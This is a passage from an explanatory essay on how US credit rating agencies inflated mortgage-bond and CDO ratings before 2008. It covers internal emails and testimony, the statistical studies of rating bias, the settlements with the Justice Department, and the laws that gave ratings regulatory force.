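The SEC (2009) was more cautious in written testimony a year later, reporting that the agencies did not appear to have taken steps to stop market share from influencing ratings or criteria. That finding describes a missing safeguard but does not establish that any rating changed.

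Bankers exploited the agencies' fear of losing business. In May 2006, when S&P was changing its mortgage model, a UBS banker wrote that S&P's ratings might come out five notches (steps on the full rating scale) below Moody's. The banker warned that this was "gonna kill your resi biz" and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch on its CDOs. The threat was credible because a bank that needed two ratings could drop the strictest of the three agencies. In the same exchange, S&P staff said they had not intended to lose a significant number of deals.

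Banks also complained about individual analysts. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's lawyer and analyst, testified that Clarkson had asked the investment banks which analysts were difficult. According to Michalek, Clarkson then told him he was on the list and asked for a reason not to fire him. The complaint against him was that he made too many comments on deal documents.

### The model that S&P did not adopt

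Frank Raiter ran S&P's residential mortgage group from 1995 to 2005. The *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) describes in unusual detail how an agency can keep using a model that its own staff doubt. S&P's model, LEVELS, estimated each loan's chance of default and used those estimates to calculate the cushion each tranche needed against losses. The 1996 version was based on records of about 250,000 loans, and the next version, introduced around the start of 2003, used about 650,000. Raiter's team then collected records of 2.8 million loans.

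By early 2004 the team's preliminary analysis suggested that the model in use underestimated the risk of some subprime and Alt-A loans. (Alt-A borrowers have better credit than subprime ones, but often little proof of income.) S&P did not adjust the model until March 2005. To Raiter's knowledge, it never adopted a version based on the 2.8 million loans. Senior managers had refused to fund that version in the 2003, 2004 and 2005 budgets without giving a reason.

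Raiter and the subcommittee explain the delay differently. Raiter blames thrift and complacency. With S&P already rating between 92 and 96 percent of residential mortgage deals, he says, market share was "not a problem", and managers mistook the profits of a protected oligopoly for their own skill. The subcommittee relies on a March 2005 email by Frank Parisi, a director in S&P's mortgage research, who wrote that S&P could have released version 6.0 months earlier if it had not needed to "massage" its figures for risky loans "to preserve market share". Raiter's account puts most of the blame on the captive market, in which case charging investors instead of issuers might have changed little, while Parisi's puts it on pressure to keep issuers' business. Both men worked close to the model, and both could be right, since managers can underfund a project and also welcome its delay.

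Parisi wrote in the email that cushions needed raising beneath the B and BB subprime tranches and the B, BB and BBB Alt-A tranches, but did not list the AAA tranches. But lower tranches of mortgage deals were used to build CDOs, so an error there could end up beneath the AAA tranche of a CDO.

S&P did strengthen the model in July 2006, when it began to require 40 percent more protection for BBB subprime tranches. In the earlier example of a CDO built from tranches that absorb pool losses between 5 and 10 percent, with an AAA cushion of 30 percent, this change moves the tranches up to cover losses between 7 and 12 percent. The AAA slice then starts to lose money at a pool loss of 8.5 percent instead of 6.5. If 20 percent of the borrowers default, AAA holders lose nothing instead of 43 percent.

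Neither S&P nor Moody's applied its tougher model to bonds it had already rated. A bond rated BBB before the change kept that rating and could go into a new CDO as a BBB bond. S&P also revised its CDO model in the summer of 2005, then held it back for more than a year while staff debated how to justify not retesting old deals with it. The Levin report dates the delay using a long run of emails in which S&P staff expected the new model to force downgrades and disrupt the market. These emails are better evidence than one colourful message because they show the same people returning to the same problem for months.

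Raiter's belief that prompt adoption of the larger model would have made the worst loans unprofitable to package is doubtful. A bank facing a stricter S&P could have gone to Moody's and Fitch, as UBS threatened to do. Most of those 2.8 million loans also presumably dated from years of rising house prices, so the larger model might have had little data on a national fall in prices.

### Passing a test whose answers are known

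S&P gave bankers a copy of CDO Evaluator, the software it used to rate CDOs, so they could try out a deal before submitting it. This kind of openness shows issuers what an agency requires and lets investors check its calculations. But it also lets a bank look for assets that pay a high interest rate because the market considers them risky, even though the model treats them as ordinary.

The arrangers of a CDO called Comstock were already marketing its structure to investors when S&P introduced new cash-flow assumptions. In a February 2006 message, one of the arrangers wrote that they were "happy to comply, if we pass", but would ask for an exception if the deal did not pass.

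The analysts' questions could be just as predictable. In January 2007 an S&P analyst asked two senior colleagues whether to take special care over a Goldman Sachs deal full of loans from Fremont, a subprime lender with a poor record. One replied that S&P treated Fremont's loans no differently. The other asked whether the borrowers' credit scores were current and approved going ahead when told they were. Moody's and S&P rated five of the deal's tranches AAA that spring, and by April 2010 all five were rated junk. A bank that knew a lender's poor record would not affect the rating had an incentive to buy loans from such lenders.

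### Too few analysts and unchecked loans

Between 1995 and 2005, revenue in Raiter's group grew tenfold and the number of ratings grew five- or sixfold, without a similar increase in staff. Documents for a deal often arrived in the early hours of the day it was due to close. Several managers asked S&P's chief criteria officer for structured finance how many ratings an analyst could handle each month without quality suffering. They hoped the answer would force the firm to hire, but they never got one.

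Moody's had similar problems. In May 2006 an employee there worried in an email that the team could not give complicated deals "the attention they really deserve", and that a bank, probably Credit Suisse, was taking advantage of the light review. The SEC under Cox treated the volume of work as the main cause of the shortcomings it had found. That explanation is kinder to the agencies than the subcommittee's, but they were earning record profits and could have hired more people.

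The SEC found that none of the three agencies did due diligence to check that the loans were as the banks described them, and that no rule required it. A bank sent S&P a data file with at least 85 facts about each loan. S&P ran the file through the model and relied on the issuer's promise to buy back any loan that turned out to be misdescribed. According to Raiter, the firm discouraged its analysts from even using the words "due diligence", for fear of legal liability. In November 2007, when S&P was planning to review the lenders behind the loans, an employee commented that it "should have been doing this all along."

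By then, agency staff had known for some time that the data might be false. In August 2006, an S&P director in the group that evaluated loan servicers wrote of "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud". The next month, a colleague reported that the head of surveillance was seeing losses in the high 40s to low 50s percent, probably meaning the share lost on each failed loan. The colleague wanted to publish the data but thought it might be "too much of a powder keg". An agency that assumed a 40 percent loss per default would have badly underestimated losses, and its CDO ratings would have been even less accurate.

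### What a rating cost

By the subcommittee's account, a rating could cost an issuer $135,000 on a mortgage-backed security and $750,000 on a CDO, far more than the agencies had typically charged for an ordinary bond in the 1990s. The agencies earned their highest fees on CDOs, whose AAA ratings were the most sensitive to a small error, so they had the least reason to be confident in them.

Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's business that rated subprime CDOs, testified that the wider CDO group brought in over $200 million in the first half of 2007, about a fifth of the agency's revenue. Bankers and agency staff sometimes discussed fees and ratings together. In June 2007, a Merrill Lynch banker accepted a higher fee for a CDO called Belden Point on the understanding that Moody's would "try to get to some middle ground with respect to the ratings". All three agencies had rules to keep analysts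 out of fee discussions, but the SEC found that some key participants in the ratings at each agency could still take part.

### Moody's in September 2007

Kolchinsky's account of September 2007 is the closest thing in the record to a test of what happened when accuracy conflicted with business. According to the *Statement of Eric Kolchinsky* (2010), colleagues reported early that month that Moody's was about to severely downgrade subprime bonds from 2006. They needed time to work out the new grades, while banks were pressing Kolchinsky's group to finish the last CDOs, using a rating method that relied on the old grades.

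Kolchinsky believed that issuing new ratings based on inputs known to be wrong would be securities fraud. He raised this with a manager, who did nothing, and then with someone more senior. On 21 September Moody's announced a procedure for marking down subprime bonds that were going into CDOs.

In mid-October, days after Moody's downgraded more than $33 billion of subprime bonds, its managing directors received an email about a drop in the company's share of CDO deals, from over 98 percent to 94 percent. Kolchinsky's manager immediately asked for an account of the missing deals. Later that month, the manager moved Kolchinsky to a smaller job with less pay, which Kolchinsky calls retaliation.

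The email is milder than the story told about it. The writer wondered whether issuers were saving money by using Fitch or whether the drop was a blip, and noted that the share by value was still 97 percent. A firm may want to know why it is losing customers even in a bad month. Kolchinsky also had a grievance, since Moody's had suspended him by the time of the hearing. But the public announcement of 21 September supports the central claim that the inputs had been wrong.

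Kolchinsky says most analysts were honest and knows of no explicit order from senior managers to lower standards. But managers understood that losing market share could cost them their jobs, and in a boom, when loans were performing well, it was easy to find a respectable reason for a looser method.

### How far the emails can be trusted

The best-known evidence is an instant message from April 2007, in which an S&P analyst told a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The message shows that one analyst had a low opinion of the process, but not whether the rating was wrong or how many colleagues agreed.

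The larger problem is that the subcommittee's staff chose about a hundred exhibits from tens of millions of pages, and they were looking for signs of trouble. The Merrill Lynch email shows what a short extract can leave out. The day before the hearing, the subcommittee learned of a longer version, in which Moody's had told the bank that its analysis was independent of any discussion of fees. Levin disclosed this and added the longer email to the record. The longer email changes how the exchange reads, but it doesn't settle whether the fee influenced the analysis, since Moody's would have denied it whether or not it did.

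Other exhibits favour the agencies. In June 2005 an S&P employee wrote that changing criteria to win a deal put the whole firm at risk, and that staff should tell issuers the criteria were not negotiable. In July 2007 another wrote that they had never seen a more ethical organisation, so if S&P ever collapsed as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had, the cause would be arrogance.

Kolchinsky testified that Moody's had an unofficial policy of discussing controversial matters in person rather than by email. Market share was an exception because managers thought it so important. The surviving emails may therefore overstate how much managers talked about market share and understate how much they discussed matters they considered too sensitive to write down.

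Emails are good evidence of who knew what, and when. They can disprove the claim that nobody inside the agencies had noticed the bad loans, and they can show that managers took business into account when setting criteria, as the August 2004 message does. Determining whether the grades would otherwise have been different requires data on the bonds.

### The agencies' defense

The agencies' main reply was that they had misjudged house prices, as had nearly everyone else. In the *Testimony of Deven Sharma*, S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that S&P had issued most of the criticised ratings before the second half of 2007 and had improved its process since. Sharma conceded that the assumptions behind many of those ratings had failed. At the Commission's June 2010 hearing, the investor Warren Buffett said that the agencies had made the same mistake as almost everybody in the country, including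 himself. Buffett's company was then the largest shareholder in Moody's, but the point has independent support. In 2004 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, thought a nationwide plunge in house prices unlikely.

The agencies' other defense was that they had warned people. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, testified that the firm had published warnings from July 2003 and tightened its assumptions. S&P asked in the title of a September 2005 report who would be left holding the bag. These two defenses are hard to reconcile, since an agency that saw the danger in 2003 can hardly claim to have been surprised in 2007. The most charitable reading is that the agencies saw lending standards slip but did not expect house prices to fall everywhere at once. The deposit insurer's 2004 report presented a similar view, but also identified subprime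 borrowers as a group whose losses could rise sharply if prices did fall.

House prices cannot explain why the agencies left loan data unchecked or held back models that their own staff thought better. In the autumn of 2007, McDaniel told employees that Fitch and S&P "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005, and that everything was investment grade. A chief executive has an obvious reason to blame rivals, but it is striking that he blamed competition rather than the housing market.

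The Commission's majority called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". Three of the four dissenting Republicans also listed failures in credit rating among the causes, but added that buyers had failed to examine the assets behind the ratings.

### The settlements with the Justice Department

No trial ever tested this evidence in full. The US Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013, alleging that it had defrauded investors. S&P's lawyers argued that its public promises of independence were "puffery", too vague for an investor to rely on, but the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. S&P also claimed that the government was punishing it for downgrading US government debt in 2011.

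S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half to the Justice Department and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. It withdrew its claim of retaliation and signed a statement of facts acknowledging that its executives had considered the effect on its business with issuers when deciding how to test and release updates to the CDO model. It did not admit to breaking the law. The signed statement is still stronger evidence than one employee's email, and it confirms part of what the subcommittee had inferred about the delayed model.

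Moody's settled with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia in January 2017 for nearly $864 million, also without admitting liability. In its statement of facts, Moody's acknowledged that for some mortgage securities and CDOs it had used a more lenient standard than the one it published, and had not told investors about the difference.

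## Statistical studies of whether the ratings were inflated

Economists have tried to work out from the bonds themselves how much business worries changed the grades.

The studies bear on three claims that public debate tends to confuse. The mildest is that the ratings were wrong, meaning that AAA bonds lost more than the grade allows for. A stronger claim is that the ratings were biased, meaning that the agencies consistently rated bonds higher than their information justified. The strongest is that they did so because issuers chose and paid them. An agency that requires a 20 percent cushion against losses on loans that turn out to need 25 percent has made an error. If it does this on deal after deal while its own data point to 25 percent, it is biased. Even then, fees might not be the cause, since an agency can also be too confident in house prices out of habit.

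### What AAA holders lost

The best evidence in the agencies' favor is the record of losses. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, assembled data on nearly all American home-mortgage securities that private issuers sold up to 2008 and added up their losses through 2013. Securities first rated AAA lost 2.3 percent on average, and the subprime ones among them lost less. A small share of the securities accounted for most of the losses. Ospina and Uhlig concluded that the agencies had misrated AAA mortgage securities only modestly.

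A loss of 2.3 percent, though small for an investor, is large for an AAA bond. In *Ten Years of Evidence*, a review of research on the crisis, Griffin (2020) puts the chance that an AAA corporate bond defaults within five years at about one in 1,000. If a typical mortgage security had seven years in which to lose money, and a bond loses half its value when it defaults, a 2.3 percent loss corresponds to a default rate of about 0.66 percent a year. That is close to the bottom of investment grade on the Fitch scale that Coval and colleagues used. However, a single bad outcome cannot prove that the agencies misjudged the odds, and these losses came in a national housing slump that may have been one of the rare events an AAA tranche is not expected to survive.

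Investors who had to sell did much worse than those who could wait. According to Griffin, an index of AAA subprime securities issued in 2007 fell by 75 percent and had recovered to only half its original value by the end of 2013.

CDOs also did much worse. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2011), whose work Griffin's review draws on, counted 727 CDOs made from mortgage bonds and other asset-backed securities between 1999 and 2007, worth $641 billion. They estimated that write-downs would reach $420 billion, or 65 percent of the original value. About 80 percent of a typical one of these CDOs was rated AAA. Even if the losses wiped out everything below the AAA slices, those slices would still have lost roughly $290 billion, more than half their value.

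The same slump can produce both results, because pool losses that leave a mortgage deal's AAA tranche untouched can wipe out the lower tranches from which banks built CDOs. Banks also multiplied the exposure by turning $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds into $140 billion of CDO collateral, partly through credit default swaps, which let a CDO take on a bond's risk without owning it. One failed bond could therefore damage several CDOs.

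A 2020 paper from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the agencies on different grounds, finding that ratings still ranked default risk correctly. Inflated ratings can also do this, because an agency that rates every bond two steps too high keeps them in the right order. The ranking was also not consistent across products. AAA mortgage securities lost 2.3 percent on average and AAA slices of CDOs lost more than half, although S&P described its ratings as "a uniform measure of credit quality globally and across all types of debt instruments".

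### Loss cushions that did not keep up with the loans

Losses alone cannot show that ratings were biased. A test for bias needs a measure of risk that uses no hindsight. In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) built such a measure for 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals, which contained 12.1 million loans and made up nearly 90 percent of the deals issued from 2001 to 2007. For each half-year of deals, they refitted a simple model of mortgage default using only data available before those deals came out. The model used facts about borrowers and loans that the agencies' own models also used. Its expected default rate for each deal let the economists compare the AAA cushions of equally risky deals from different years.

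The average cushion beneath the AAA tranches grew from 2001 to the end of 2004 and then stayed about level until mid-2007, even though the loans were getting worse. For deals of equal risk, the cushion shrank between early 2005 and mid-2007 by 13 percentage points for subprime and 3 for Alt-A. These are large drops compared with the average cushion over the whole period, which was about 18 percent of a subprime pool and 7 percent of an Alt-A pool.

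Ashcraft and colleagues consider three explanations for the decline. First, the agencies may have deliberately looked past short-term swings in house prices, which would explain why they did not respond when price growth slowed. Slower price growth accounts for about half of the decline, but the cushions still shrank relative to risk when the economists held price growth fixed. Second, the agencies may have reacted late to past defaults. Early defaults were high on loans from 2001 and 2002 and low on loans from 2003 to 2005, so a slow agency would have tightened its standards first and loosened them later, as the agencies did. Third, the agencies may have relaxed their standards when the volume of deals, and therefore of fees, was at its peak. This fits the years after 2004 but does not easily explain why standards tightened before then. The economists say their results are not conclusive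 about incentives.

The study also compared deals issued in the same quarter, which removes the effect of any shock that hit them all alike. Subprime deals with thicker cushions tended to hold worse loans, so the ratings contained some information. But among deals with the same cushions, a 10 percent higher default rate projected by the simple model went with 8 to 15 percent more early defaults. Deals with many "low-doc" loans, whose borrowers gave little or no proof of their income, did worse still.

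The same patterns held within each year's deals, including the early ones that the crisis barely touched. This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' house-price defense, since a basic model using the same kind of data as the agencies could have improved on their ratings years before prices fell. The poor results of low-doc deals also fit Skreta and Veldkamp's theory that shopping inflates ratings most on assets that are hard to judge.

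Some of the error came from false data. Griffin reports that 48.8 percent of the loans in private mortgage securities had at least one of three defects: an inflated appraisal, an undisclosed second mortgage, or a borrower who falsely claimed to live in the house. Undisclosed second mortgages affected about a tenth of the loans and raised the chance of default by 70 to 97 percent. Even an honest agency using this data would have been too generous. But false data cannot explain why cushions did not grow as the reported risk rose, because Ashcraft and colleagues measured risk from the same kind of data.

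### AAA slices larger than the agency's own model allowed

CDOs allow a more direct test of bias, because an agency's model calculates how much of a deal should be rated AAA. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares one agency's model results for 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 with the ratings the agency gave. It does not name the agency, but a later paper identifies it as S&P.

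According to Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft, 63.4 percent of the average CDO qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency rated 75.5 percent AAA. They call this 12.1-percentage-point difference the adjustment, and it was positive in 84 percent of the deals. After a low point in 2003 and 2004, it grew every year, reaching 18.2 points in 2007.

An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model, and rating committees said they also considered the experience of a CDO's manager, insurance against losses, emergency credit lines and any surplus of assets over debts. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained very little of the adjustments. CDOs with a larger surplus received smaller adjustments, the opposite of what the agency's reasoning implied.

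The AAA share calculated by the model was a much better predictor of how much AAA the agency added. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest calculated shares, the model's figure was 42.6 percent, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the highest, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, the AAA slices were similar in size even when the assets behind them were very different.

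CDOs with large adjustments did worse than the others. If the committees had known something useful that the model left out, these CDOs should have done at least as well. By July 2009, ten extra points of adjustment were associated with roughly 20 to 40 percent higher odds of a more severe downgrade, depending on which other factors the calculation included.

The figures for different types of CDO complicate the picture:

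| What the CDO held | Number of CDOs | Average adjustment | Share of AAA ratings that the agency had cut by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 96 | 10.4 points | 24.0% |
| Loans | 393 | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Mortgage and other asset-backed securities | 373 | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Other CDOs | 54 | 14.7 points | 63.0% |

CDOs made from mortgage securities received the smallest adjustments and suffered the most downgrades. Most of the damage must therefore have come from the model's inputs rather than the committee's later adjustments. The model took the mortgage tranches' ratings as given. Griffin adds that the agencies assumed defaults on those tranches were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of around 0.01, although data from before the crisis supported a higher figure. The adjustments are good evidence that the agency favored issuers, but they don't explain well why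 mortgage CDOs in particular collapsed.

Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had not followed its own published standard, which set the highest acceptable chance of default for each grade. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of AAA CDOs met only the limit for AA, a lower grade. From then on, almost all new CDOs met the AAA limit, but the agency kept applying the AA limit when it reviewed older ones. Griffin and Tang searched for a public announcement of the change and found none.

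The looser limit enlarged the AAA tranche by only 2.7 points on average, so it mattered much less than the adjustment. With both removed, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. By the draft's estimate, the 916 CDOs were therefore worth $86 billion less than their ratings implied.

Griffin and Tang's comparison is the strongest statistical evidence of bias, because it uses the agency's own model and published limits and does not depend on knowing what happened to house prices. But they could not see the committees' reasoning. Some factor missing from their data might justify part of the adjustment, though that factor would also have to make CDOs more likely to fail.

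### Bonds with one rating and bonds with two

If issuers shop among honest agencies, bonds with a single rating should be worse than that rating suggests. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, tested this on the securities inside CDOs and found that tranches with a single rating, especially those rated only by S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. They called this suggestive evidence of shopping, and Ashcraft and colleagues found the same weakness in the few subprime deals with only one rating. But two or three agencies had rated more than 80 percent of the tranches, as Benmelech and Dlugosz acknowledged, so shopping for a single rating could not explain most of the collapse.

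Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite when they examined the CDOs themselves rather than the securities inside them. Among 2,790 CDOs with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches, those rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than those rated by only one of them. The odds of an "event of default", a formal breach such as a missed interest payment, were about 0.28 times as high for deals with one rating as for deals with both, or 0.37 times after accounting for the interest that investors had demanded.

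The two studies tracked different things over different periods. Benmelech and Dlugosz's data ended in January 2008, before many of the severe downgrades. When Griffin and colleagues looked only at CDOs made from asset-backed securities, they still found that deals with two ratings did worse than deals with one. However, only about 11 percent of the deals had a single rating, so the comparison relies on a fairly small group.

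Unlike the naive buyers in the theory, investors seem to have suspected ratings shopping. They demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on CDOs with only one rating. At a smaller estimate of 0.04 points, the difference was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer on a typical AAA tranche, roughly three times the fee for a new rating. Banks therefore had a good reason to pay for a second rating even if it gave investors no new information.

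Griffin and colleagues then examined 716 CDOs for which they had both Moody's and S&P's assumptions. The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by an average of 30 percent, and their estimates of default correlation differed by 57 percent. In the same model, the two sets of assumptions produced AAA slices that differed in size by about 10 percent. Yet in the larger sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave an AAA to 96 percent by value.

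Moody's and S&P appear to have reached agreement by adjusting toward each other. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more AAA than S&P's, S&P raised its AAA amount about 7 percent above its own model's result. Moody's adjusted in the same way, but only about half as much. The agencies did not discuss ratings with each other directly, though a banker could tell one what the other would accept.

CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered larger downgrades, which is hard to explain if S&P moved toward the Moody's view because it was useful information that made its ratings more accurate. Where S&P had initially judged the assets riskier than Moody's did, it also cut its ratings further than Moody's did once the crisis came. The agencies seem to have returned to their original views when there was no more new business to win. This fits the earlier models in which agencies bent their ratings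 to win fees better than those in which banks shopped among honest agencies.

### Whether payment caused the bias

Every agency in these samples earned most of its money from issuers, so none of the studies could compare ratings of the same bond under two payment models. Economists have instead looked for differences in how much a particular issuer or piece of work mattered to an agency's income.

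In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2011; journal version 2012), He, Qian and Strahan tested whether large issuers of mortgage securities received better ratings than small ones. They compared tranches with the same grade. If the agencies had favored large issuers, those issuers' bonds should have been riskier than their ratings suggested and should have lost more value later. They found that large issuers' bonds did lose more value, mainly among those issued between 2004 and 2006.

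Investors noticed at least part of the difference. HousingWire reported that the extra yield on large issuers' tranches was about 10 percent higher than on small issuers' tranches with similar ratings in the boom years (for example, 0.55 percentage points instead of 0.50). Prices still mostly followed the ratings. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, found that ratings were much more closely related to prices than to later defaults, after accounting for what was known about the loans. Investors could therefore have paid slightly less for large issuers' bonds and still overpaid by a lot.

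The results of He and colleagues suggest that customers' importance affected their ratings, since an honest mistake about house prices should not favor large issuers. But Ashcraft and colleagues pointed out that an early version of the study had no information on the loans or the structure of each deal. Large issuers might have sold loans with flaws that the agencies overlooked rather than chose to forgive. Efing and Hau (2015), whom Griffin cites, examined the business relationship more directly and found that agencies gave more favorable ratings to the banks that brought them more rating business.

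Griffin concludes from the literature as a whole that the agencies inflated ratings to please the banks, but concedes that most of the studies lack strong causal instruments, meaning outside changes in incentives that would work like a randomized experiment. Griffin has an interest in the question, having consulted for the Justice Department on its cases against S&P and Moody's. Much of the evidence Griffin reviews concerns an issuer's power to take its business elsewhere, which is separate from the fact that the issuer pays.

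*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) comes closest to isolating the effect of incentives because it compares two departments of one agency. One department rated new CDOs. The other, the surveillance department, monitored CDOs after their sale and had less reason to worry about winning business. The rating department made more favorable assumptions about the same deals, and CDOs with the more favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. Changes in a CDO's assets between the two assessments did not explain the gap, nor did the time between them or the 2007 market collapse. If the rating department had followed the surveillance department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's main test.

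## How laws made ratings a requirement, and what that was worth

Banks pressed the agencies for AAA ratings because investors wanted AAA bonds, and many investors wanted them for legal reasons. By the early 2000s, American rules used ratings to determine what a money-market fund could hold, which bonds a savings institution could own and how much capital a bank or insurer needed. These rules are partly why Levin's inquiry saw the mass downgrades of 2007 as the trigger of the crisis.

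### How an opinion acquired legal force

In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or better at the price they had paid, but made them write down part of the value of lower-rated bonds. A 1936 rule barred banks from buying bonds below investment grade. By Partnoy's account, more than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bonds did not qualify. Missouri's bankers protested that the government had delegated its judgment to private firms whose records did not justify it. The Comptroller answered that bank directors were still responsible for what they bought. Before the ban, agencies had rated bonds only after issuers sold them. Afterward, issuers wanted the rating first, because a bond house could almost never sell a lower-rated bond to a bank.

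The 1936 ruling referred to "recognized rating manuals" and named no agency, so a new firm could in principle win recognition by publishing a good manual. The SEC ended that possibility, more or less by accident, in 1975, when it revised the rule on how much of their own money broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for themselves and for clients) must keep in reserve. The rule makes a firm subtract a percentage of each holding's market value from its net worth, a deduction known as a haircut. The SEC wanted smaller haircuts on bonds that were safer and easier to sell, and it used ratings to identify them. To stop firms from relying on a rater that nobody trusted, it counted only the ratings of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. The SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003) notes that the Commission adopted the term solely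 to set haircuts.

The rule did not define the term. SEC staff decided case by case which agencies qualified, and sent each one a letter promising not to recommend action against firms that used its ratings. According to the SEC's *Rating Agencies and the Use of Credit Ratings* (2003), the most important criterion was wide acceptance in the United States by the main users of ratings. A new agency therefore needed users to get the status, but it was hard to attract users without it. The staff recognized four more agencies after 1975, but all four merged into others, and by the end of 2000 only Moody's, S&P and Fitch were left.

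Other lawmakers and regulators used the NRSRO category. A 1984 federal law meant to widen the market for mortgage securities covered only those with one of the top two grades from at least one NRSRO. The Labor Department, which oversees private pension plans, granted exemptions that let plans buy asset-backed securities from banks they already dealt with, but only if approved agencies had rated the securities highly. Savings institutions could not own bonds rated below investment grade, according to the Congressional Research Service. Partnoy counted more than 1,000 references to NRSROs in a database of securities regulation alone.

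### What happened to money-market funds

A money-market fund invests in short-term debt and tries to keep its share price at one dollar. An SEC rule that took effect in 1991 limited such a fund to holding 5 percent of its assets in "second-tier" commercial paper, which had the rating agencies' second-highest grade for short-term debt. No more than 1 percent could go to any one second-tier issuer.

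Two Federal Reserve economists, Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, studied the effect, and Partnoy relies heavily on their figures. Money funds' holdings of second-tier paper fell from $24.7 billion (8.2 percent of their assets) in the second half of 1989 to $23 million (0.01 percent) by December 1991. The extra interest that second-tier issuers paid over first-tier ones rose from 0.21 percentage points in June 1990 to 0.47 in February 1991. Fitch gained 15 to 20 new clients because a fund now needed top ratings from two agencies.

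The rule probably did not cause all of this. The share had already fallen to 4.2 percent in the first half of 1990, before the SEC proposed the limit that July, and several issuers with good ratings had just defaulted. The funds also ended up holding far less than the 5 percent the rule allowed, presumably because some managers were afraid of the paper or of having to explain it to customers. Still, the second-tier market shrank while first-tier issuers borrowed more, and a single rating grade separated the two tiers.

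### Capital: what a grade was worth to a bank

Capital is the money that a bank's or insurer's owners stand to lose before depositors or policyholders do. It is expensive because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders, so a rule that requires less capital for a bond makes the bond more attractive.

State regulators oversee American insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC sorted bonds into six classes by their ratings and gave each class its own capital charge. The four federal agencies that then supervised banks and savings institutions (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS) set similar rating-based capital charges for banks' securitizations in a joint rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2001). It took effect in January 2002.

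| Rating | Capital a bank needed for $100 million of securitized bonds, 2001 rule | Capital an insurer needed for $100 million of bonds, late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | $1.6 million | $0.3 million |
| A | $4 million | $0.3 million |
| BBB | $8 million | $1 million |
| BB | $16 million | $2 million |
| B | separate, stricter rules | $4.5 million |

Moving from an A bond to an AAA one did not lower an insurer's capital charge, but it lowered a bank's by $2.4 million. If the legal value of ratings inflated them, the inflation should have been greatest at the rating steps where the charge changed.

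A bank's required capital is the value of each asset times its risk weight times 8 percent. If a bank directly holds $100 million of home mortgages that qualify for the 50 percent weight, it needs $100 million × 50% × 8% = $4 million of capital. The same amount of loans in the 100 percent category requires $8 million. AAA tranches have a 20 percent weight, so $100 million of them requires $100 million × 20% × 8% = $1.6 million. With $4 million of capital, a bank could hold $100 million of the mortgages or $250 million of the tranches. If capital costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money (an invented but plausible figure), the $2.4 million difference in capital between $100 million of the mortgages and $100 million of the tranches is worth $240,000 a year, or 0.24 percentage points of interest on the tranches.

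An AAA tranche should need less capital than the loans behind it, because the holders of the lower tranches take the first losses. But the table gave the same 20 percent weight to the AAA slice of a CDO. In the earlier CDO example, a 20 percent default rate costs the holder of the mortgages $8 million, twice the capital held against them. It costs the holder of the CDO's AAA slice $43 million, about 27 times the capital held against it.

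Some commenters on the proposal warned the regulators that ratings might become unreliable once they set capital charges, because market discipline would no longer keep the agencies careful. They also warned that the bank paying for a rating had an interest in the result. The regulators replied that investors' reliance on ratings disciplined the agencies. But many investors relied on ratings because rules required them to, which weakens this reply.

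The regulators did accept one criticism. Their proposal had let a bank use the highest rating on a traded bond, which commenters said would encourage rating shopping, so the final rule made banks use the lowest. But the rule counted only existing ratings, and a traded bond needed just one, so an issuer could avoid the strictest agency's rating by leaving that agency out of the deal.

The American rule anticipated Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital that regulators from the main financial centers completed in 2004. Basel II built ratings into capital rules worldwide. For banks using its more advanced method, the risk weight on the safest AAA tranches could be as low as 7 percent, or $560,000 of capital per $100 million. US regulators did not start applying Basel II until 2008, so it explains little of the American boom.

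### The regulatory license argument

Partnoy proposed in 1999 that these rules had changed what an agency sells. Ratings had once been valuable only for the information they gave investors. Once a rule makes low-rated bonds more costly to hold, a high rating also spares the issuer and the buyer that cost. Partnoy calls this relief a regulatory license.

He explains the consequence with an imaginary meat grader called Upton Sinclair, Inc. Shoppers pay for Upton's grades, through the price of meat, only as long as the grades are accurate. Then the Department of Agriculture decides that people may buy only Grade A meat and that only approved graders may award the grade. Upton can now give Grade A to meat full of fat and filler without losing business, as long as it keeps the Department's approval. Its reputation with shoppers matters much less than its standing with the Department. Limiting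 the number of approved graders also lets them charge more.

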